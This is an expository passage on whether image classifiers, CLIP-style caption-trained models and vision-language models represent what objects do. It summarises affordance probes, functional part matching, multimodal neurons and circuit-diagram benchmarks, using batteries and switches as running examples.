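The networks did far better than guessing on categories they had no affordance labels for, but part of this success may come from resemblance between categories. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a network that learned from some breeds that people can pet dogs would do well on the others. Wang and Tarr do not report keeping similar categories together when choosing which to hold out. Holding out all vehicles or all kitchenware at once would be a harder test. The retrained networks may also have learned to name the held-out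 categories before retraining. The networks trained from scratch did not have this advantage, and with extra copies they scored only two percentage points lower.

Wang and Tarr compared intermediate activations for ten pictures from each of 30 categories. In the last of ResNet-18's four main blocks, the networks trained on affordances had started to place pictures with similar labels close together, but an ordinary ImageNet classifier had not. This suggests that learning to name objects does not by itself make a network group them by what people can do with them. However, Wang and Tarr show the patterns without giving a number for the match, and, as with the odd-one-out tests, the classifier could still contain some of this information.

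They also synthesised pictures that activated each output unit. The picture for "sit" contained chair-like shapes, "climb" produced something like stairs, and "fill" produced containers. The picture for "watch" had a dense texture in the middle of the frame, perhaps because televisions look like that. These pictures show how things that people sit on, climb, fill or watch typically look. The network predicted "grab" and "drive" for a wall with prominent white bars, apparently because the wall looked like a bar or a road.

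The labels could not have taught the network much more than this. People labelled object names, so every chair counted as something to sit on, even if the one in the picture was broken. Wang and Tarr distinguish actions like "sit", which a network may be able to infer from shape, from actions like "eat", which require past experience with the object. They do not report accuracy separately for the two groups. Powering a torch is more like "eat", because a battery's shape does not show that it contains the right chemicals.

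### Probing newer models for usable parts

Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) tested whether affordances can be read from models that were not trained on them, in *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*. They froze each model and trained a linear probe to mark the regions of a picture that allow each of seven actions, such as cutting. They used 11,800 pictures for training and 14,020 for testing. The models included DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and SAM, which outlines objects.

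The probe worked best on models that had done well on an earlier benchmark of three-dimensional shape. Zhang and colleagues then gave the probe extra information about depth and the direction each surface faces. This helped a lot with CLIP and SigLIP but very little with DINOv2, whose activations seem to contain most of that information already. This is consistent with the probe finding blades and bowls by their shape. But the team compared only six models, which differ in many other ways, so the link between shape and affordances could have another cause.

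A second experiment compared DINOv3's activations for a patch showing a mug's handle with its activations elsewhere. In scenes where only ring-like shapes were visible, every ring matched the handle, whatever its colour or material. When the camera moved to show the whole objects, rings that did not belong to a cup matched it much less closely. DINOv3's activations for a part therefore depend on the object it belongs to as well as its shape. Similarly, its activations for the nub of an AA cell might depend on whether the rest of the cell is visible.

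None of these models is an image classifier, but *One-Shot Open Affordance Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) includes one model that learned from class labels, DeiT III. The study trained a small additional network on each model's activations to predict where people would interact with an object. It compared each predicted map with a map based on human data. If both maps are scaled so that their values add up to 1, their similarity is

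SIM = Σᵢ min(*P*ᵢ, *Q*ᵢ)

where *P*ᵢ and *Q*ᵢ are the values at position *i*. Identical maps score 1, and maps that don't overlap score 0.

| Model | Learned from | SIM, familiar objects | SIM, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | Class labels | 0.378 | 0.321 |
| CLIP | Captions | 0.384 | 0.327 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures without labels | 0.425 | 0.360 |

The ordinary classifier did about as well as CLIP, so learning class labels is enough to make some of this information available. DINOv2 scored highest on both familiar and new objects, but all three models kept about 85% of their score on new ones. DINOv2 therefore seems better at locating usable parts in general, but no better at helping the additional network apply what it learned to unfamiliar objects.

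Maps like these mostly show where a hand would go. On a wall switch, a correct map would mark the lever, which a model could find without any information about electricity.

### Matching a kettle's spout to a bottle's neck

A kettle and a bottle look quite different, but both can pour. *Weakly-Supervised Learning of Dense Functional Correspondences* (Stojanov, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can match the parts that do the pouring. The paper defines a function as an effect that one object can have on another object or substance, so striking something with a hammer counts but holding the hammer does not.

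To establish the right answers, the researchers lined up three-dimensional models of two objects as if both were doing the same job. For example, a kettle's spout overlapped a bottle's neck. Points that ended up close together counted as matching. The real-world test contained more than 500 pairs of photographs and covered 13 functions. Given marked points on the working part of the object in one photograph, a vision model had to find the matching points in the other. A match counted as correct if it fell within 23 pixels of the right place in an image 224 pixels wide.

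| Method | Correct matches, same category | Correct matches, different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | 41.1% | 27.6% |
| DINOv2 | 57.0% | 35.6% |
| DINOv2 plus spatial training | 63.1% | 42.1% |
| DINOv2 plus spatial and functional training | 63.9% | 47.7% |

Without further training, DINOv2 was well above chance even across categories, but much less accurate than within a category. Stojanov and colleagues also trained a small network on top of it in two ways, with the results shown in the last two rows. In spatial training, the network learned to match the same point on one object from different viewpoints. In functional training, it learned to give similar activations to parts that do the same job. Spatial training contains no information about function, yet it produced more than half of the improvement across categories, from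 35.6% to 42.1%.

Functional training mattered much more when the model had to find the working part itself. Stojanov and colleagues scored this by average precision, which is higher when a model ranks its correct matches above its wrong ones. Across categories, DINOv2 scored 0.32, spatial training raised this to 0.34, and combining spatial and functional training raised it to 0.68. So DINOv2 can match a spout to a neck fairly well if someone points out the spout, but it contains little that identifies the spout as the part for pouring. It would be unfair to expect more of DINOv2, because it isn't told which function matters, while the trained network received the function as text.

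To produce the labels for functional training, GPT-4 listed the part of each object that performs each function and described how it looks, and a second model, CogVLM, located the part in pictures. The trained network may therefore have learned how the parts on GPT-4's list usually look. The computer-made test objects came from the same list of 160 categories as the training objects, so that version of the test does not show whether the network can find the working part of an unfamiliar kind of object.

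The method assumes that parts with the same function tend to look alike. This is reasonable for pouring, since any spout has to be a narrow channel open at the end. It is less reliable for objects in unusual roles. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) uses the example of pounding with a pot, where the bottom corresponds to the face of a hammer. For electrical devices, the assumption often fails completely. The chemicals in a coin cell and a car battery do the same job, but they are hidden inside.

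### What a successful probe has learned

If a probe correctly marks which objects in a set of photographs can hold water, the network may represent that ability, or only a shape that usually goes with it, such as a hollow with a rim. Alternatively, the network may only recognise mugs, bowls and buckets, and the probe may have learned from its training labels that these hold water. In that case, the knowledge about water is in the probe's weights, not the network's.

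Different test pictures would separate these explanations. The table shows how each kind of probe should respond.

| Test picture | Probe that learned a list of categories | Probe that reads hollow shapes | Probe that reads the ability to hold water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladle, with no ladles in training | Unreliable | Right | Right |
| Hot-water bottle, with none in training | Unreliable | Probably wrong | Right |
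| Colander, with none in training | Unreliable | Wrong | Right |
| Bowl with a visible hole in the bottom | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Like the ladle, Wang and Tarr's held-out categories make it unlikely that a model relies on a simple list of categories, but they cannot rule out that it relies on shape. The colander is a lookalike. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) use lookalikes in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* to test whether models such as CLIP distinguish looking like an object from being one. A cartridge fuse would be a good lookalike for a battery because it is also a small cylinder with metal caps, but it interrupts a current instead of driving one.

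A bowl with a hole can no longer hold water, although its makers intended it to. A probe for affordances should therefore reject it, while a probe for intended function should accept it. If experimenters don't decide which of the two they are testing before they use broken objects, they could count either result as a success.

Probes also need a baseline for shape. Zhang and colleagues added depth and surface direction to the models' activations, but it would be useful to compare a probe trained on depth and surface direction alone. If it did as well as the probe on DINOv2, there would be no reason to think DINOv2 represents anything beyond shape. The experiment with invented devices would combine several of these controls.

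### What a photograph leaves out

According to one argument, a still photograph cannot determine an object's function. A dummy battery, for example, has the case of an AA cell but contains only a piece of metal or wire. It fills an empty slot in a device that needs fewer cells than it has room for. From the right angle, its photograph could be identical to that of a real cell. A classifier must give the same answer for identical pictures, so it can't be right about both. The same applies to a full and an empty battery, or a working switch and one with burnt contacts.

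The argument is sound, but it limits certainty more than accuracy. If 99% of things that look like AA cells are real batteries, a classifier that calls them all batteries will be right 99% of the time, and the best probability it can assign is 0.99. Looks can also be good evidence of function because function often constrains design. A hand-operated switch needs a part that a finger can move, and an AA cell has a nub because the device has to make contact with its positive end.

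One reply is that people looking at the photograph can't see the chemicals either. They infer that the object is a battery from its looks and from what they know about such objects. A dummy would fool an engineer too, so being fooled by one isn't enough reason to deny that a classifier represents batteries.

But the engineer knows, independently of the picture, that the cell may be flat, that a bulb or a voltmeter would settle the question, and that an object containing only a wire isn't a battery, however much it looks like one. An image classifier can't receive information about what the object contains, because its only input is the picture. Stark's program was limited, but it could test its first guess by applying a force.

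Image classifiers might therefore still represent function, but they would have to learn about it from labels and pictures. Class labels provide a little information, because the people who chose the pictures knew what switches do. Photographs of objects in use provide more. A network could learn that a finger often rests on a switch, or that bulbs are more often lit when the wires around them form a loop. But it would be hard to learn from still pictures that pressing the switch *causes* the bulb to light, because each picture shows only one moment.

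The difficulty is smaller for electrical circuits, because some of what matters can be visible. If the wires are in view, a photograph can show most of the connections, though it can't show a break under the insulation or a dead battery. A photograph is therefore better evidence of whether a circuit is closed than of whether a cylinder is a battery.

Seeing inside an object would not always show what it is for either. The metal basin in *Culture Affordance Atlas* is physically the same in both places, so a person or a program needs information about its owners to know its function.

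## What training on captions adds

Captions can supply some of the information that photographs leave out. For example, the caption "Replacing the flat battery in my watch" would connect a picture of a small grey disc with a word, a device and a job. Models trained on captioned pictures have so far compared well with ordinary classifiers. CLIP came closest to people in its reliance on local shape, SigLIP solved most of the object anagrams, and caption-trained models generally agreed better with human odd-one-out choices. But these models also learned from far more pictures, so the captions may not be the reason.

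### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, or vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of captioned pictures and adjusts the encoders' weights to make each picture's vector more similar to its own caption's vector and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch.

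Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, multiplied by a scale factor. The loss is

loss = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [log(exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ)) + log(exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ))]

Half of this loss measures how well the model picks out the right caption for each picture, and the other half measures how well it picks out the right picture for each caption. Researchers call it a contrastive loss because it contrasts matching pairs with mismatched ones.

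Suppose a batch contains an AA cell, a car battery and a lipstick, and the scale factor is 20. The picture of the AA cell has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.25 with the car battery's and 0.20 with the lipstick's. The scaled values are 6, 5 and 4, which give the correct caption a probability of 67%. To lower the loss, training moves the picture towards its own caption and away from the other two captions, including the car battery's. So the contrastive loss does not directly reward grouping batteries together. Any such grouping has to come from what their captions have in common.

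To classify a picture with CLIP, an experimenter writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photograph of a battery", and chooses the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's. The list of classes can therefore include batteries, which ImageNet-1k lacks. However, class names can be ambiguous. CLIP's developers noted that ImageNet's "crane" could be a bird or a machine. Similarly, "switch" could mean a light switch, a piece of network equipment or a set of railway points.

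### What a caption adds to a label

ImageNet labels a switch as class 844, and nothing in the labels relates that number to lamps or electricity. In captions, though, "battery" appears beside words like "charge", "power" and "replace", for coin cells as well as car batteries. The text encoder can use these patterns to give similar vectors to captions about different batteries. The image encoder then has to produce similar vectors for pictures of a disc-shaped coin cell and a box-shaped car battery.

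A fixed label could achieve part of this. If ImageNet had a battery class containing both objects, training would also bring their representations closer together. Captions can also relate batteries to chargers and torches, and they vary in detail, so one picture of a coin cell might be captioned "battery" and another "CR2032".

When a model is trained on captions, its image encoder still receives only pixels. It could match pictures to captions by learning separate appearances for coin cells, AA cells and car batteries, and giving all three similar vectors. The text encoder would then contain the information about charging and power, while the image encoder would represent only appearances, grouped by the captions they match. Many captions also don't mention function.

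### Units that respond to a thing and its name

In 2005, neuroscientists described a human neuron that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found comparable units in CLIP's image encoder. One responds to photographs and sketches of Spider-Man and to the word "spider" written in the picture. Another responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". Goh said most of CLIP's neurons show some evidence of this behaviour, according to Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021).

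Units in models trained on captions go further than the detectors in older classifiers by responding to things that don't look alike. In an older classifier, the unit for vertical rails responded to cradles, buses and fire escapes, which look alike in that respect. A unit in a caption-trained model responded to both a man in a red and blue suit and the letters of "spider". These have no obvious visual property in common, so the unit probably combines them because they occur with similar captions. A unit that responded to an AA cell, a car battery, the symbol for a battery and the written word would also be hard to explain by looks alone.

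A model trained on captions might still not represent batteries as such. CLIP's Spider-Man unit also responds to other heroes and villains from the same comics, so it covers things associated with Spider-Man as well as the character himself. A similar unit for batteries might respond to chargers and torches. Not every ability has its own unit, either. CLIP can often tell whether a photograph comes from San Francisco, but Goh and colleagues found no San Francisco unit.

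Later work found such links outside CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a language model that was trained only on text and then given visual features from an image model. Some of its units responded to particular image features and made related words more likely in the output. A unit that connects pictures with words can therefore belong to a language model that never trained on pictures. In CLIP itself, researchers have moved from studying single units to studying directions, such as the sparse autoencoder feature for crashes that Stevens and colleagues found in 2025.

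### An apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP's ability to read also causes mistakes. It correctly classified a Granny Smith apple that Goh and colleagues showed it, but when they attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with near certainty. In a follow-up, Stanislav Fort wrote the correct class names on test pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

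When CLIP classifies a picture containing both an apple and the word "iPod" as an iPod, it may still have information about the apple. The test allows only one answer, so, as in the cue-conflict experiment, the result shows only which cue has more weight. Better wording of the class captions greatly reduced these mistakes, which suggests that the information about the apple was present.

Written labels are a particular problem when testing CLIP on batteries, because most batteries are printed with text such as "AA" or "1.5 V". CLIP could classify a battery correctly from the text alone. An experimenter could check by photographing batteries with the printing covered, and lipsticks with "1.5 V alkaline battery" printed on the case. If CLIP classified the covered batteries correctly but also classified the lipsticks as batteries, it would have information about how batteries look but give more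 weight to the words.

### Whether language or data makes the difference

Larger and more varied data can bring some of the same benefits without captions. Networks trained on large labelled collections also matched human groupings more closely, and DINOv2, which learned without labels or captions, was better than CLIP at locating usable parts of objects. To isolate the effect of language, researchers have to compare models trained on the same pictures.

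In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary classifiers, mostly ResNet-18s, with added information from a language model. They added it in two ways, without changing the pictures or their labels.

In explicit guidance, the language model turns a written description of each class into a vector. If *V*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the network's activations for pictures *i* and *j*, and *L*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the descriptions of their classes, the added loss for a batch of *N* pictures is

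alignment loss = (1/*N*²) Σᵢⱼ (*V*ᵢⱼ − *L*ᵢⱼ)²

If the descriptions of a lamp and a telephone have a similarity of 0.6 but the activations for their pictures have a similarity of 0.1, training moves the activations closer together. Two pictures from the same class have the same description, so the similarity between their descriptions, *L*ᵢⱼ, is 1, and training moves their activations closer together whatever the description contains.

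In implicit guidance, the activations pass through part of a language model before the classifier's final layer. The weights of that part stay fixed while the rest of the network is trained. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 58.7 | 65.6 | 60.0 |
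| Skewed CelebA | 61.3 | 72.1 | 75.9 |
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 64.3 | 65.2 |

The last two rows report tests of whether a network relies on a misleading cue. In Skewed CelebA, the network classifies faces as male or female. It trains mostly on blonde women and non-blonde men, and the test pictures reverse this pattern. In Waterbirds, water birds appear in front of water during training and in front of land in the hardest test pictures. Explicit guidance raised accuracy on those pictures from 12.5% to 18.2%, and implicit guidance to 20.2%. Both methods also made networks classify cue-conflict images more by shape and less by texture.

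Gowda and colleagues then tested whether the meaning of the descriptions mattered by using a language model with random weights, descriptions from other classes, and class names alone. DN4IL, in the last column, contains the same kinds of objects in six styles, from photographs to quick sketches. The network learns the styles one after another.

| Text used for explicit guidance | CIFAR-10 | Skewed CelebA | DN4IL |
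|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 61.28% | 24.15% |
| Language model with random weights | 91.09% | 67.25% | 22.27% |
| Descriptions of the wrong classes | 93.05% | 68.85% | 24.78% |
| Class names | 94.97% | 70.00% | 26.27% |
| Correct descriptions | 95.12% | 72.11% | 27.71% |

The team concludes that the gains come from the content of the language. The DN4IL results support this, since the wrong descriptions brought almost no benefit. On CelebA, however, a language model with random weights produced more than half of the improvement, perhaps because the added loss pulls pictures of the same class together regardless of the language. CelebA also has only two classes here, and swapping two descriptions doesn't change how similar they are to each other. If the team mismatched them that way, the CelebA results can't show whether the correct pairing matters.

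A similar doubt applies to implicit guidance. When the researchers scrambled the language model's trained weights, accuracy on CelebA still rose from 61.3% to 70.9%, about two-thirds of the full improvement.

Language therefore seems to help when the pictures are held fixed, but often by only a few percentage points, and some of the gain has other causes. These results don't settle what captions did for CLIP, because Gowda and colleagues used one description per class rather than a caption for each picture. A more direct test would be to train two copies of one network on the same pictures, one with captions and the other with class labels taken from those captions.

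### Naming parts and following wires

Many newer systems connect an image encoder like CLIP's to a language model that writes answers. Researchers have tested these vision-language models on electrical circuits, mostly using diagrams. A brief search found no comparable benchmark made from photographs of real components and wires.

One of the main difficulties with batteries is that they vary in appearance. Circuit diagrams remove this difficulty by using the same standard symbol for every cell, a long line beside a short one, whether the real object is a coin cell or part of a car battery. A classifier can recognise the symbol by its appearance, and most of the remaining difficulty is in working out how the components are connected.

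Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knossos and Ariadne*, asked models to list every part in a diagram and every connection between the parts. A program had generated the diagrams, so the correct answers were known exactly. The 1,200 test diagrams include 200 electrical circuits, along with food webs, computer networks and three other kinds. The score for connections is

F1 = 2 × correct connections / (connections reported + connections in the diagram)

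The score for parts works the same way. The last row of the table shows Qwen3-VL-8B after training on 18,000 similar diagrams, using a method that first lists the parts and then looks for connections from a few parts at a time.

| Model | Parts, all diagrams | Connections, all diagrams | Connections, electrical circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.2% | 46.1% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.4% | 70.4% | 56.9% |
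| GPT-5.6 | 96.8% | 81.1% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, specially trained | 97.8% | 91.6% | 86.4% |

All four models found nearly all the parts, but the parts had written labels, so the models could often have read the names without recognising the symbols. The scores for connections are much lower, even though they give credit for partly correct answers. If a cell, a switch and a bulb form a loop and a model reports only two of the three connections, it scores 80%, although its answer describes an open circuit.

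Special training helped a lot on diagrams from the same generator but less on diagrams from elsewhere. On one set of real network diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B's score for connections rose only from 49.8% to 53.2%. GPT-5.6 scored 94.4% on simple diagrams and 76.8% on difficult ones, which generally have more connections and crossing lines. Guo and colleagues compare models only with one another, so these scores don't show how far the models are from human performance.

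*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) did include a human score, on a simpler task. The model must name the component at the end of one wire in a drawing of a breadboard, a board for connecting electronic parts, with wires running to between four and ten components. In the standard version, each wire has one of five colours, and the one person tested was right 99.5% of the time.

When all the wires had the same colour, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right only 27% of the time. Guessing would be right about 16% of the time (Berman and Deng give 14.3%, the figure for seven components). The human score comes from a different version of the test, so it can't be fairly compared with the 27%. Every model except one did better when each wire had its own colour, which suggests that they often matched the colours at the two ends instead of following the wire.

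In the single-colour version, each extra crossing reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of a correct answer by about 41%. Tracing wires unreliably could produce this pattern, but Berman and Deng could not rule out a more sophisticated shortcut. They tested the models in April and May 2025, and later results from Guo and colleagues suggest that models have improved at following connections, though the two tasks differ.

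### Recognising and predicting what an electrical circuit does

A vision-language model can sometimes name an electrical circuit's function without correctly listing its connections. *CircuitSense* (Akbari, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested these abilities separately. GPT-4o listed the connections correctly in 70% of cases and identified the function in 95%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 24% and 68%. GPT-4o and Gemma may have recognised the typical drawing of an amplifier, for example, much as a classifier recognises the typical look of a switch. Qwen2.5-VL was better at connections (68%) than function (20%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 95%.

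Recognizing a familiar drawing is not enough to predict voltages and currents, unless the model has memorized the answer. *CircuitReason-1k* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,000 problems from university textbooks and problem books. An answer counts only if every requested quantity is right.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 84.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 84.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.0% |
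| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.8% |

The scores are impressive, and most of the problems need several steps. In one error, a model answered with an intermediate current, 1 A, instead of the current the question asked for, 3 A. Yang and colleagues do not report a human score. The problems come from published books, so some may have been in the models' training data, along with their solutions.

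Akbari and colleagues tried to measure how familiar problems affect models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 81% of their textbook problems correctly with multiple-choice answers and 70% when it had to write its own. On newly generated electrical circuits, it got 19%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70%, 35% and 6% in the same three conditions. The team attributes the drop to reliance on memorised patterns.

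Memory is probably not the whole explanation, because the new problems required a general formula, which can be harder to derive than a number. The team also examined 100 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro to derive such formulas. The model identified the components correctly in 97% of them, but worked out the impedance (the equivalent of resistance for alternating current) at the output in only 8%, so recognising the parts was evidently not the main obstacle. Testing the 2026 models on newly generated circuits as difficult as the textbook ones would show how much of their 84% depends on familiar problems.

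### Separating the image encoder from the language model

A language model can learn from text alone that batteries drive current and that a gap in the circuit stops it, so a correct answer about a picture doesn't show that the image encoder represents any of this. The encoder may have supplied only the shape of a symbol or the letters beside it. Several tests can help to distinguish what the encoder represents from what the language model learned from text.

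| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the picture | The answer is still correct | The question or the language model's memory was enough |
| Open a gap in the loop | The answer doesn't change | The model isn't using that connection |
| Train a probe on the image encoder | The probe is right where the written answer is wrong | The encoder contains information that the language model doesn't use |
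| Train the same probe | The probe fails where the written answer is right | The language model worked it out from other information, or the probe was too simple |

Yang and colleagues used the test without pictures to choose their problems, checking that a question's text did not give away what the diagram showed. In another check, a model had to pick the right diagram for a question from two similar ones. Yang and colleagues don't report how the nine models scored without the diagrams. Those scores would show how many answers the models could remember or guess.

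Changing a picture tests whether a model uses what is in it. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) applies this method to visual illusions and finds that many models give the same answer after a change that should reverse it. A reliable model would change its answer when a small gap is opened in an electrical circuit, but keep it when a change makes no difference, such as sliding a wire along its terminal.

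*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models' written answers with probes at three stages: the image encoder, the connection to the language model, and the language model's output. This comparison can show where information becomes hard to read. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) cites other research which found that these models underuse what their image encoders capture and rely on expectations from language.

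The language model can also make up for a weak image encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three vision-language models built on CLIP and found that CLIP's activations contained meaningful information the language model could use directly. When they limited how much the visual activations could draw on the surrounding image, the language model largely recovered the lost performance. It might therefore recognise a battery by combining a nub, a casing and a terminal that the image encoder had not put together.

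An experimenter could test what captions add to the image encoder itself by leaving out the language model and training probes on two encoders, one trained with captions and the other with labels on the same pictures. The probes would be trained on AA cells and car batteries, with lipsticks and toolboxes as counterexamples and all printing covered, then tested on coin cells and coat buttons. If only the probe on the caption-trained encoder classified the coin cells as batteries and the buttons as non-batteries, captions would have added something useful for recognising batteries. The encoder might still have learned the look of coin cells from their captions, so the experimenter would need to remove coin cells from both encoders' training pictures.
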